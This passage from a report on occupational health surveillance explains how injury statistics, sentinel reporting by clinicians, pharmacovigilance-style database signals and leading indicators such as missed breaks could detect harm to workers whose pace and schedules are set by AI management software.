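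Gradual injuries are especially easy to miss. In one state, the survey captured up to three-quarters of amputations but at most half of cases of carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve in the wrist that repetitive hand work can cause. The review *Global reporting and underreporting of occupational diseases* found only two studies that estimated under-reporting of occupational diseases for a whole country, and their estimates ran from 50% to 95%.

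On-site clinics can keep cases off the injury log without breaking any rule, because first aid is not recordable, no matter how often a picker returns for it. Cooper says the line between first aid and medical treatment is thin and that companies often exploit it. The clinic's list of visits may be more useful to an investigator than the injury log.

The official count also leaves out the self-employed, including most platform workers, so it misses many of the people software has managed the longest. It does include agency workers, and the company that supervises them must record their injuries, but many employers interviewed by the Bureau's researchers were unsure about this duty. Who counts as the supervisor is even less clear when a subcontractor's driver follows a route and pace set by the client's software.

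Even when the rules cover people in insecure jobs, their injuries are less likely to be recorded. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared Sweden's national injury register with an insurer's records for 2013. From the overlap between the two lists, the study estimated that 22.6% of injuries to workers in precarious jobs were in neither, compared with 15.0% for workers in secure jobs. It excluded the self-employed, companies with fewer than ten employees and injuries that build up gradually, which include some of the groups and conditions most relevant to AI managers.

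Injury rates capture hardly any psychological harm, because US rules set an extra condition for recording a mental illness. Employers log qualifying cases under "all other illnesses". In 2025, private employers reported 10.2 illnesses of all kinds per 10,000 full-time workers. At that rate, the 500-person warehouse would record one illness about every two years, so, as with amputations, a year without one would be little evidence about workers' mental health.

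### When the software changes first

Employers rarely publish how often they update their AI managers, so suppose the example warehouse gets a new version every quarter. Each version then covers only 250,000 hours of work and about six expected cases, and a version that raised the risk by 30% would trigger an alarm about one time in eight. Combining the year's four versions gives a larger count but dilutes the effect of a single harmful version, which would raise the expected total for the year from 25 to just under 27.

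Disorders that develop slowly make this worse. The Bureau acknowledges that an annual survey may miss conditions that appear long after exposure. A picker whose wrist pain takes 18 months to need treatment has worked under six versions by then. One of those versions may have caused the pain, or the total number of reaches under all six may have. The current version has not been running long enough to cause a wrist disorder, so the employer can truthfully report that nobody has developed one under it.

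Which version of the model was running matters less if the harmful setting stays the same after an update. For example, a new model may keep the old target of 120 items an hour. An investigator who knows each week's target can combine all the weeks at 120, whichever model was running, and compare their injury rate with the rate for the weeks at 100. An agent that rewrites its own instructions is harder to study this way, because there may be no stable setting by which to group the weeks.

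### What injury rates can still do

Injury rates are still useful for measuring the size of a problem. In 2025, US warehouses had 4.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers, twice the average for private industry. The same definitions apply across the country, so such comparisons are possible even though the records are incomplete.

The rates are much less useful for finding a cause. Couriers and messengers had 7,700 more recorded cases in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of 11.4%. Routing software could have contributed, but so could a larger workforce or more parcels. Cases in which employers restricted people's work or moved them to other duties rose by 9,500, so all other cases must have fallen by about 1,800. Part of the change may therefore reflect how employers handled injured workers.

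Comparing injury rates between sites can show where to look. The Bureau publishes the spread of rates for workplaces of similar size in the same industry, and a warehouse that stays in the worst 25% for several years is worth visiting. A single bad year is weaker evidence, especially at a small site. OSHA recommends judging an employer's safety record by several measures, of which injury data is only one.

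Injury rates are most useful when someone already suspects a particular change and the employer can introduce it in stages. Suppose a company with 100 warehouses like the one in the example picks 50 at random to receive a new version and leaves the others on the old one for three months. If the new version raises the risk by 30%, the company can expect about 406 cases in the first group and 313 in the second, a difference that a test at the 5% significance level would detect about 97% of the time. Both groups go through the same season, so a holiday rush would not distort the result as it could in a before-and-after comparison. The company would have to record the hours worked under each version, which the standard injury forms do not require.

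## Sentinel surveillance of work-related disease

In sentinel surveillance, a single case can prompt an investigation, whereas an analyst comparing injury rates may need dozens of cases to see a new hazard. Health officials decide in advance which illnesses always need an explanation, ask clinicians to report them, and send someone to the workplace when a report comes in.

### One case as a reason to investigate

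The idea comes from efforts to judge the quality of medical care. Mullan and Murthy (1991) report in *Occupational Sentinel Health Events* that obstetricians reviewed every maternal death in New York City in the early 1930s, and that such deaths then fell sharply. In 1976 the physician David Rutstein and colleagues turned this into a general method by listing conditions for which a single case would justify asking "Why did it happen?" The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) reproduces their abstract on its page *Occupational Sentinel Health Events SHE(O)*.

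Rutstein's group applied the method to work in 1983. The group defined an occupational sentinel health event as a work-related disease, disability or untimely death that may prompt a study of the workers and their workplace, or serve as a warning that the workplace needs safer materials, better engineering, protective equipment or medical care. It listed 50 conditions, each linked to a documented agent, industry and occupation. Some, such as the dust diseases of the lung, rarely occur without exposure at work, so the diagnosis alone points to a workplace cause. Others, such as lung cancer and leukaemia, have many causes, so a doctor has to know the patient's job before suspecting that work was the cause.

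Mullan and Murthy updated the list in 1991, bringing it to 64 conditions. The additions included carpal tunnel syndrome and "fish-fancier's finger", a skin infection that aquarium workers can catch. They reviewed 314 articles and put 85 on hold until other studies confirmed the findings. They did this with single case reports, reports of cases from only one workplace, and all questionnaire studies.

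These rules keep weak claims off the list, but they would also exclude much of the evidence on AI managers because it comes from surveys. The agents on the list are mostly chemicals, microbes and radiation. The closest to a work-rate target is "cumulative trauma", which Mullan and Murthy give as the cause of carpal tunnel syndrome in meat packers.

### From a doctor's report to a workplace visit

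Many US states had long required doctors to report occupational disease, but doctors had little guidance on what to report and most health departments lacked the resources to respond. Baker (1989), in *Surveillance in Occupational Health and Safety*, describes how NIOSH tried to fix these problems with the Sentinel Event Notification System for Occupational Risks (SENSOR), which began in ten states in 1987 and 1988.

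NIOSH first limited surveillance to six conditions: silicosis, occupational asthma, pesticide poisoning, lead poisoning, carpal tunnel syndrome and hearing loss from noise. It preferred conditions that were frequent or severe, that a doctor could link to work in an individual patient, that appeared soon enough for the hazard still to be there, and that there was a practical way to prevent. Baker's volume rates stress-related symptoms as less useful to report because preventing them is more complicated.

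Each state then recruited "sentinel providers" (doctors, clinics or laboratories likely to see such cases) and gave them reporting guidelines. For carpal tunnel syndrome, a doctor was to report any patient who had compatible symptoms and at least one link to work, such as repetitive hand movements or colleagues with the same complaint. The doctor phoned or posted the report to a surveillance centre, usually in the state health department. Staff there applied a stricter case definition, which also required a physical sign or an abnormal nerve test, and decided whether to follow up.

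It makes sense for doctors to report cases on weaker evidence than the health department requires to count them, because a patient's colleagues remain exposed while the doctor waits for certainty. The health department needs a stricter standard because it cannot compare one year with the next if it counts every sore wrist.

After confirming a case, officials could advise the patient, screen colleagues for early signs of the disorder, and recommend workplace changes. For a wrist case, they would know the employer, the department, the worker's main tasks, and how many colleagues had similar symptoms. The recommended data did not include who or what set the pace of work.

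Sentinel systems are good at finding known diseases in new places. Fine (1999), in *Surveillance and Occupational Health*, reports that asthma surveillance in one US state showed the importance of metalworking fluids and of isocyanates, chemicals used in foams and paints. In another state, dermatitis reports drew attention to fibre-reinforced plastics. Baker's volume describes SENSOR's role in discovering new causes of disease as only "secondary", and that role depends on doctors informally mentioning odd clusters.

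### Three diseases that observers noticed first

In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich told US authorities that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that starts in the blood vessels. All three had worked with vinyl chloride, the gas the plant used to make PVC plastic. John Creech, a physician at the plant, had made the connection. By early February four cases were known, the first diagnosed in 1967.

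Doctors estimated that only about 25 people in the country developed this cancer each year. At that rate, a workforce of 1,000 would have one case roughly every 8,500 years, so nobody needed a statistical test. OSHA soon cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1. The warning could have come earlier. Cesare Maltoni in Italy had already found the same tumour in rats exposed to the gas, but manufacturers had kept the results confidential.

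In May 2000 an occupational physician told Missouri's health department about eight people with severe lung disease who had worked at the same microwave-popcorn factory. Their illness resembled bronchiolitis obliterans, a scarring of the smallest airways, and four were on waiting lists for lung transplants. NIOSH examined the factory's current workers that November and found airway obstruction at 3.3 times the expected rate overall, and at 10.8 times among those who had never smoked. The main suspected cause was diacetyl, an ingredient of butter flavouring that regulators considered safe to eat.

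NIOSH had nearly made this discovery in the mid-1980s, when it investigated two young workers with similar lung disease at a company that mixed flavourings for bakeries. It suspected something in the mixing room but did not identify the agent. Under the rules for updating the sentinel list, even the eight Missouri cases would have gone on hold, because they came from a single workplace.

The third cluster was at a pork plant in Austin, Minnesota. Interpreters noticed that they were translating similar complaints of weakness and numbness for different Spanish-speaking patients, all of whom worked at the plant. The state health department learned of the cluster on 29 October 2007. Investigators at first described 12 cases, whose symptoms began between November 2006 and November 2007. The count later reached 24 across Minnesota and Indiana. The patients had worked at or near a station where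 staff used compressed air to blow the brains out of pigs' skulls. Contact with the resulting mist had apparently led their immune systems to attack their own nerves. The plant stopped using the technique.

The plant had used compressed air for years before the outbreak, so investigators looked for what had changed. Line speed had gone up, and they examined it because more heads an hour could mean more mist and splashing. They did not establish that speed caused the outbreak. An investigator of an AI manager would also have to ask whether a faster pace had caused harm, because a technique that is tolerable at one pace can be dangerous at a faster one, and whoever raises the pace may know nothing about the technique.

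These diseases were rare enough to stand out, and the patients shared a workplace. Someone also had to meet or hear about several of the patients to notice the pattern. That took about a year in Minnesota and more than six years in Kentucky.

### Searching a database for unusual pairs

If many doctors send their cases to one database, a computer can search it for patterns too scattered for any one doctor to see. France has had such a database since 2001. Doctors who suspect that a patient's illness comes from work can refer the patient to a specialist centre in a hospital. The specialist investigates and records the disease, the exposures, the job, the industry and how likely the disease is to be linked to work. The network that runs the database, called RNV3P until 2023 and now RNV3PE, records around 30,000 consultations a year, according to *RNV3PE* (2024), a page from Anses, the French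 health and safety agency that coordinates the network.

Bonneterre, Bicout and De Gaudemaris (2012) argue in *Application of Pharmacovigilance Methods in Occupational Health Surveillance* that compensation records are a poor place to look for new diseases because they are designed for pairs of disease and exposure that are already known. They instead searched the French database using methods borrowed from drug safety. Their 81,132 observations from 2001 to 2009 contained 11,627 different pairs of disease and exposure. They compared seven statistical measures for picking out unusual pairs and chose one of the simplest, the proportional reporting ratio, because more complex measures worked no better on these data.

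The ratio compares how large a share of reports a particular harm makes up in two groups. Suppose a database holds 200 reports from AI-managed sites, of which 12 concern fainting, and 5,000 reports from elsewhere, of which 60 concern fainting. Then:

proportional reporting ratio = (12 ÷ 200) ÷ (60 ÷ 5,000) = 6% ÷ 1.2% = 5

Fainting makes up five times as large a share of the reports from AI-managed sites. Drug-safety analysts commonly treat a pair as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the pair, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* uses these thresholds, for example. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from what they would be if fainting were equally common in both sets of reports. About three of the 200 reports would then concern fainting.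 The actual count is 12, which gives a statistic of about 32, so this example easily meets all three thresholds.

The database does not record how many workers its reports are drawn from, so the 200 reports could come from 10,000 workers or from a million. A ratio of 5 therefore does not mean that AI-managed workers are five times as likely to faint. Drug databases have the same limitation, and *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* warns that such ratios cannot estimate absolute or relative risk.

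Publicity can inflate the ratio without anyone else falling ill. If a news story about fainting in AI-managed warehouses prompts doctors to send in ten older cases, the count becomes 22 out of 210 and the ratio rises to 8.7. Duplicates also inflate the ratio. If a nurse and a doctor each reported the same six people, the 12 reports cover only six cases. Removing the copies leaves six out of 194 and a ratio of 2.6. Drug-safety researchers therefore usually remove duplicates first, as in *Post-marketing safety profile of lumacaftor/ivacaftor in cystic fibrosis treatment*.

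An increase in other reports can also hide a signal. If the AI-managed sites sent in another 400 reports about sore shoulders, fainting would make up only 12 of 600 reports and the ratio would drop to 1.7, below the threshold, even though the same number of people had fainted. An AI manager that doubled every kind of complaint would leave each complaint's share unchanged and produce no signal. Harm from software that makes work generally faster or less predictable could be missed this way, because such software may slightly increase every kind of complaint.

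Bonneterre and colleagues propose that the computer remove known pairs and that specialists then investigate the rest. The specialists will probably dismiss most signals. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes a pilot study of about 500 statistical signals from British family doctors' records, in which reviewers dismissed more than 400 at the first check. In the French network, a signal that specialists don't dismiss can lead to an alert. EU-OSHA's *Alert and sentinel systems* describes alerts ranging from notices for the network's own members to warnings for national authorities.

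The database has also picked up harms of the kind AI managers may cause. *Programmed health surveillance and detection of emerging diseases in occupational health* (Bonneterre, Faisandier and colleagues, 2010) reports a significant rise between 2001 and 2007 in referrals to the hospital centres for mood and adjustment disorders linked to psychological and organisational demands. More workers may have become ill, or doctors may have become more willing to attribute illness to work.

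### Why reports do not arrive

All of this depends on clinicians sending reports, and many do not. French law requires every physician to report diseases that may come from work, so that the government can update its compensation tables, but *The French Musculoskeletal Disorders Surveillance Program* notes that they seldom do. Even when a scheme asked occupational physicians to report for only two weeks at a time, about a third of them took part in 2008, according to Santé publique France's *Surveillance programme of Work-related Diseases (WRD) in France*.

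Patients can also keep a case out of official records. Homère, Delézire and colleagues (2024) estimated that France's official count missed between 55% and 60% of work-related musculoskeletal disorders in most years from 2009 to 2019. Cases went unreported mainly because employees did not know the procedure, the diagnosis was incomplete, or employees refused to report. Most of those who refused feared losing their jobs. Workers ranked by software may have the same fear.

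Europe has few systems for catching new work-related diseases early. EU-OSHA's *Methodologies to identify work-related diseases* reviews them and finds that they cover mental ill health and some groups of workers poorly, have weak links to prevention, and often fail to collect data on workplace exposure. Each of these gaps would matter for detecting and preventing harm from AI managers. The agency's *Alert and sentinel approaches for the identification of work-related diseases in the EU* (2018) analyses 12 systems in more depth. One of them, SIGNAAL, is an online service in which Dutch and Belgian experts collect suspicions about new links between work and ill health. It suits unforeseen harm better than a fixed list of diseases does, because a doctor can report a suspicion before anybody has named the disease.

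A smaller group of committed reporters may be more useful than a reporting duty that most doctors ignore. *Epidemiological and performance indicators for occupational health services*, a Belgian feasibility study, suggests choosing motivated occupational physicians by location, industry and diagnostic skill. However, these physicians may never see the people most at risk, such as delivery riders, who often have no occupational physician.

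### A sentinel list for AI-managed work

Existing sentinel lists were not designed for workplaces managed by AI. The newest US plan, *Occupational Disease Surveillance* (2023) from the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, selects eleven conditions for a national report. These include heat illness, which an excessive work pace can make more likely, but no psychological condition.

A list for AI-managed work should probably begin with sudden events. Unlike a slow disease, a worker's collapse has a date and time that an investigator can match to the AI manager's logs. The table lists three possible events to start with.

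| Event | When to report it | Who might report it | What an investigator should obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse on shift | A worker faints, or needs emergency care for heat or exhaustion, while software sets the pace | Ambulance crews, emergency doctors, on-site nurses | Targets, breaks and temperature in the hours before |
| Crash while rushing or exhausted | A worker crashes while trying to meet a deadline set by software, or after a short night between shifts that software scheduled | Emergency doctors, trauma clinics, police | Route, deadline, recent shifts and any late changes |
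| Self-harm after automated dismissal | A person self-harms or dies by suicide within 30 days of a dismissal or suspension that software decided or recommended | Emergency psychiatrists, family doctors, coroners | The decision, its wording, and whether a human reviewed it |

An emergency doctor could report some cases that an employer would never record, such as a crash on the way home after a late shift. The doctor would also have no reason to protect the employer's safety record. On-site nurses see more of the early cases, but they usually work for the employer or its contractor, so they need a way to report without going through the site manager. As the interpreters in Minnesota showed, useful observers need not be clinicians. AI incident databases are unlikely to make up for missing reports, since most collapses at work never make the news.

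A single event on this list would justify an investigation but would not show that software caused it. Suppose AI managers dismiss 100,000 people in a year, and these people die by suicide at about the general US rate of 14 per 100,000 a year. About one of them would die within 30 days of dismissal even if dismissal had no effect. Losing a job is also distressing whether a person or software makes the decision. An investigator would therefore want to compare automated dismissals with those made by human managers, and to look for anything unusual about the case. If the system sent the dismissal message at midnight and offered no way to appeal, that would be worth correcting even if its part in the death remained uncertain.

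The investigator also has to find out which system managed the patient. Medical records rarely contain this, and many lack even more basic details. CSTE, for example, has no data on patients' industry or occupation for its planned statistics on occupational cancer. A clinician could not reasonably be expected to know the name or version of a scheduling program, but could note the employer, the site, the date and time, and the patient's answer to one extra question: did a person or a computer set your pace, your hours or the penalty you received? If the employer has kept its logs, an investigator could later use those details to identify the version.

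Patients will sometimes answer wrongly, because a human supervisor's instructions may come from software. Some errors are tolerable. In the fainting example, if clinicians identified a random half of the AI-managed cases and put the rest in the comparison group, the ratio would fall only from 5 to about 4.6. But nobody can calculate a ratio if no clinician asks the question.

France has gone further than most countries in recording how work is organised. *Occupational exposure factors for mental and behavioral disorders at work* (Chamoux, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes 186 codes for factors that may contribute to mental disorders, including imposed pace, unpredictable schedules, unattainable objectives and continuous supervision by computer or video. When specialists tested the codes on 323 patients, they found an average of about four factors per person, and every factor fitted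 somewhere in the scheme.

That result comes partly from the coding scheme, in which many headings end with an "other" code. None of the published codes identifies software as the manager. A specialist might code an AI manager's constant messages as a bad relationship with management, under constant criticism or a failure to listen. That would describe the patient's experience well, but the case would look the same in the database as one caused by a human supervisor. One additional code for decisions made by software would let analysts separate the two kinds of case.

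Follow-up would also have to change. SENSOR's staff looked for other cases among colleagues at the same site. When an AI manager runs a hundred warehouses with the same settings, the people who share the exposure may be in other states or countries, outside the local health department's authority. To find them, the department would need the company's help or an agreement with health departments in those places.

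### Common, scattered and psychological harms

Sentinel surveillance works best when most cases of a disease in exposed workers come from the exposure. Baker's volume accepts carpal tunnel syndrome for this reason. It is common outside work, but some manual tasks raise the risk so much that a doctor can reasonably attribute an individual case to them. Epidemiologists express this as:

share of cases due to the exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

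If a task makes a condition five times as likely, 80% of the cases among people who do it are due to the task. But if an AI manager makes back pain 30% more likely, only 23% of the cases among the workers it manages are due to the software, and doctors cannot tell which ones by examining the patients. If doctors reported every sore back, most reports would be false alarms, but if they reported none, they would miss a harm that, across a large workforce, could outweigh a few collapses. Repeated surveys, such as the daily text messages to Danish warehouse workers, are better suited to detecting this kind of harm than case reports.

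Work-related disease is also harder to detect when the cases are scattered. In Kentucky, Missouri and Minnesota, the patients in each state had worked at the same plant. Delivery riders who use the same app may live in fifty cities and see fifty doctors, and each doctor, seeing only one exhausted rider, might blame the weather. A shared database could link these cases, but only if the doctors recorded which app each rider used. Riders who compare messages in a group chat may spot the pattern sooner.

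Psychological harm is common and hard to attribute to work, but clinicians can report it. Mental and behavioural disorders were the most frequent reason for consultations at the French occupational disease centres in 2012, at 19%. However, these patients had already been referred to a specialist because of a suspected link to work. A family doctor in a ten-minute appointment is more likely to record anxiety, prescribe treatment and leave the job out of the notes. Workers who have just been dismissed are even harder to reach, because they lose access to the on-site clinic the day they lose their job.

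## Leading indicators drawn from the manager's own records

An AI manager often records, minute by minute, what it assigns each worker and how the worker responds. Employers could check these records for signs of strain long before any worker sees a doctor. Such signs are called leading indicators, and safety specialists have argued for two decades about which ones are reliable. Much of this debate stems from an explosion at an oil refinery that had an excellent injury record.

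### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored* reports that contract workers had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their low injury rate.

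The site's recordable injury rate was about a third of the industry average. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) explains that such rates mostly count falls, trips and vehicle accidents, and reveal little about "process" hazards such as escaping gas. BP did count leaks and spills, and the number rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but nobody's bonus depended on it. For most of the workforce, half of the bonus depended on cost-cutting and a tenth on safety, measured by recordable injuries. BP even paid all staff extra for the improved injury rate in 2004, which excluded the deaths of three workers that year.

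The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that personal injury figures were the only safety measures in BP's contracts, incentive schemes and plant goals. A warehouse could make the same mistake of relying on injury figures alone. If it prevents forklift crashes and falls, its injury rate will drop, even while the work its AI manager assigns is gradually damaging the pickers' wrists.

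The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *Developing process safety indicators*, or HSG254, in 2006. According to Risktec's *Measuring safety*, this guidance grew out of an incident at BP's Grangemouth site in 2000. In January 2007 a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, criticised BP for relying on after-the-fact measures. The American Petroleum Institute published a standard for process safety indicators, API RP 754, in 2010. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes the standard's four tiers of indicators. The top two cover events with worse consequences and are suitable for public reporting, and the lower two are for use inside a plant.

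### What makes an indicator "leading"

Hopkins objects that neither the Baker panel nor HSE distinguished consistently between leading and lagging indicators. The problem with BP's indicators was that they measured the wrong hazard. The panel instead blamed BP for using lagging indicators, although its own main proposal, a count of fires, explosions, leaks and process injuries, is also a lagging measure.

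HSG254 treats safety as a series of barriers between a hazard and an accident. A company can count how often staff test a barrier on time, how often it fails a test, and how often it fails in use. HSG254 formally defines failures in tests as leading indicators and failures in use as lagging indicators, and the definition leaves out whether tests are done on time. But its examples of leading indicators include testing on time, and one of its lagging indicators counts failures in tests as well as in use.

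Suppose an AI manager must not schedule anyone for more than six days in a row. Safety staff could measure the share of rotas they checked on time, the share of checked rotas that broke the rule, or the number of people who worked a seventh day in a row. Hopkins would prefer the last measure because it is closest to the harm, provided that people work a seventh day often enough to give a meaningful rate. If they don't, staff should measure the closest earlier step that happens often enough to count. For the same reason, a single site has to track something more common than deaths, which can be tracked across an industry.

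*Safety Science* published more than 20 responses to this argument, which Mazri (2024) reviews in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*. Some contributors defended the distinction but disagreed about what it meant, and others wanted to discuss more useful matters, such as how organisations learn. In a rejoinder, Hopkins divided the definitions into two groups. One defines leading and lagging relative to each barrier, and the other relative to a single event, usually the escape of a dangerous substance. Mazri traces the confusion to economics, where leading indicators anticipate turning points that economists can agree on, but safety has no such agreed turning point.

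The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is useful, though *The Role of Leading and Lagging Indicators in OSH Performance Management* (2020) quotes the safety consultant Fred Manuele, who asked whether it had become "gibberish". A missed break and a torn shoulder muscle differ in a way that matters to the picker, and "leading" is a convenient word for the missed break. But the label isn't evidence that missed breaks predict torn muscles, so that link has to be tested.

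### Do minor events predict serious ones?

Many safety programmes assume that frequent small mishaps warn of rare disasters. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention, who wrote in the 1930s that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety trainers usually draw this ratio as a triangle.

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because it is not known how he collected and classified his cases. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes failed attempts to find the original research, and Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* adds that Heinrich revised the ratio in later editions without explanation. Manuele also rejects Heinrich's claim that workers' unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents, because it encourages employers to correct workers and leave the system alone. Employers could make the same mistake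 with an AI manager's logs. A supervisor who sees that a picker has skipped five breaks may send the picker for retraining, even though the picker's target left no time for breaks.

Even an accurate ratio would not mean that preventing minor injuries prevents deaths, since the two may have different causes. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) found mixed results in earlier research on this point. The causes clearly differ in US mining. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reports that handling materials caused about a third of the injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays but was not among the ten most common causes of death. Powered haulage, which includes vehicles and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths but only 10% of those injuries.

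Moore and colleagues also tested whether a mine's nonfatal events predicted a fatal accident there the following year, using data on 27,466 mines from 2000 to 2012. After adjusting for hours worked, each additional permanently disabling injury raised the probability of a fatal accident by 37%, and each additional near miss raised it by 2%. Less severe injuries had no significant effect. *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test for 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. It found that each near miss raised the odds by about 3% and that less severe injuries had small but significant effects, while disabling injuries had no significant effect. The two datasets overlap by seven years, so this disagreement is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

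The near-miss result appears in both studies, but it doesn't apply to every minor mishap, such as a dropped box. US mines have to report a fixed list of dangerous events even when nobody is hurt. Roof falls make up 73% of the reported events, and most of the rest are hoisting failures, fires and explosions. These events could easily have killed someone, so it is unsurprising that they predict deaths.

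The predictions are also too weak to single out one mine. A mine had roughly a 0.23% chance of a fatal accident in a given year, based on the totals that Yorio and colleagues report. With ten additional near misses, the chance would be about 0.31%. A regulator deciding which of 20,000 mines to inspect could use that difference, but a manager at one mine would hardly notice it.

The relationship also ran in the other direction, with mines reporting 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal accident. The mines may have become more dangerous, or people may have started reporting events they had previously ignored. When an employer sees reports rise after a safety campaign, the same two explanations are possible.

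### Recent evidence on leading indicators

*A state-of-the-art review of safety leading indicators across diverse industries* (2025) identified 67 leading indicators, of which training and education appeared most often. It also found that research on these indicators had neglected AI and digitalisation.

Much of the older work counts activities, such as safety meetings. Yorio and colleagues describe a five-year study of one infrastructure project in which the number of safety talks and audits predicted later injury rates. Injury rates also predicted the later number of both, presumably because managers responded to injuries by holding more talks and audits.

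*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, June 2026) looked at quality instead. Trained assessors visited sites run by 31 utility and construction organisations. They rated crews' pre-job briefings and checked what share of high-energy hazards had a "direct control". A hazard counted as high-energy if it involved more than 1,500 joules, as with a suspended load or a fall from over four feet. A direct control is a safeguard, such as a solid barrier, that still works when someone makes a mistake.

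Organisations with better briefings controlled more of the hazards, and those that controlled more had lower rates of serious injury and death. This is promising, but the study covered only 31 organisations and was not an experiment, so it may only show that well-run companies tend to have both better briefings and better safety.

The energy threshold also misses most of the harm an AI manager does to a picker. Lifting a 15 kg box by one metre takes about 150 joules, a tenth of the threshold, and the damage comes from repeating the lift a thousand times. The idea of a direct control is easier to apply to AI managers. An employer could measure the share of workers whose rest days the scheduling software cannot override, even if the AI manager or the worker requests it.

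### What the logs can show within days

EU-OSHA points out that AI systems that manage workers can themselves give early warnings of high workload, fatigue and burnout. Clemens (2025) makes a stronger case for this in *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience*, a report from a think tank that favours wider use of workplace technology. Clemens argues that sensors and algorithms can flag overexertion before it causes an injury, and that policymakers should regulate how employers use such data rather than the devices that collect it.

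Few employers seem to look for these harms. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The intersection of occupational safety and health with emerging technology* (2025) found little rigorous research on algorithmic management and safety. Organisations that adopt a technology to raise productivity are less likely to check its effects on health, and some are reluctant to share their data. The links in the table below are plausible, but with so little research, an employer would need to test them on its own workforce.

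| What the logs show | Harm it might precede | How to test the link |
|---|---|---|
| Pace above a safe limit | Wrist, shoulder and back disorders | Compare the same workers' symptoms after weeks above and below the limit |
| Skipped or shortened breaks | Exhaustion, then accidents and strain injuries | Ask about fatigue after randomly chosen shifts and compare the answers with breaks taken |
| Many consecutive days worked | Exhaustion, mistakes, crashes on the way home | Match rotas to near misses, sick leave and, with consent, crashes |
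| Fast work in high temperatures | Fainting and other heat illness | Compare the hours before each clinic visit with the same worker's other hot shifts |
| Uneven loads | Back pain among those who lift the most | Match each day's lifting to pain scores |
| Overrides, when a person cancels an instruction | Whatever the cancelled instruction would have caused | Record the reasons, and see whether sites with more overrides later have more near misses |
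| Refused tasks | Injury from a hazard that workers recognise and the software does not | Inspect a random sample of the refused tasks |
| Sudden resignations | Exhaustion, harassment or an injury nobody reported | Ask leavers about their health a month later |

Consecutive days worked is one of the easier indicators to use, because counting them takes one line of code. The count would have flagged both Luna's May rota at Andon Market and the rotas at Texas City, where some people in key roles had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. The CSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the explosion there, and the American Petroleum Institute later set limits on working hours and consecutive days.

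A pace indicator needs a safe limit, and a limit isn't necessarily safe because it appears in a settings file. Amazon's Elderwand team proposed a limit on movements per shift, but the company's trial never showed whether keeping to it prevented injuries. A heat indicator needs a second source of data, since a picking system may not record the temperature. For uneven loads, the Danish warehouse study has shown one way to match lifting records to pain.

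A rise or fall in overrides or refusals can be a good or a bad sign. Overrides may fall because the system's instructions have improved, or because supervisors have stopped reading them. A site with no refused tasks may be safe, or its workers may be afraid to refuse. A large change in either direction is a reason to ask supervisors and workers what caused it.

### Testing an indicator before relying on it

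Suppose an employer wants to know whether missed breaks predict shoulder pain. It follows 200 pickers who have no pain at the start, counts their missed breaks for four weeks, and asks about pain a month later. Of the 50 who missed the most breaks, 15 report pain, compared with 15 of the other 150.

The flagged pickers have a 30% risk of developing pain and the others have a 10% risk, so the indicator predicts pain. It also identifies half of the people who develop pain. But 35 of the 50 flagged pickers don't, so the result is a better reason to examine the job than to take any particular picker off it. The employer should also follow up anyone who resigns during the study, and then repeat the test at another site, because an indicator chosen because it fits one set of data will often do worse on the next.

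An indicator can predict harm without causing it. If a warehouse is short of staff, pickers may both miss breaks and lift more, and the lifting could be what hurts their shoulders. Guaranteeing breaks would then improve the indicator without helping their shoulders. To test whether missed breaks contribute to the harm, the employer could guarantee breaks at randomly chosen sites and compare symptoms there with symptoms at the other sites.

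### A chart for small, lasting rises

Once an employer has an indicator, it needs a rule for deciding when a change is more than chance. A single bad week means little, and a modest rise may never produce a week that looks alarming by itself. Factories have used the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, since the 1950s to detect small shifts of this kind. It adds up the excess over several weeks:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

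Here x(t) is this week's count, S(t) is the running score, and k is a reference value. The score rises when the count is above k and falls when it is below. It never drops below zero, so a long run of low counts can't hide a later rise.

Take a team that normally misses 20 breaks a week, and suppose the employer wants to catch a rise to 26. If the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the best reference value is:

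k = (26 − 20) ÷ ln(26 ÷ 20) ≈ 22.9

This is the count that would be equally likely under either average. Anything higher is better evidence for an average of 26, and anything lower is better evidence for 20. With an alarm threshold of 15, chosen here for illustration, six weeks might look like this:

| Week | Missed breaks | Count minus 22.9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | +2.1 | 2.1 |
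| 3 | 27 | +4.1 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 28 | +5.1 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 26 | +3.1 | 14.4 |
| 6 | 29 | +6.1 | 20.5 |

The score passes 15 in week six. It was last at zero in week one, so the rise probably began around week two. An investigator would start with any settings that changed around then.

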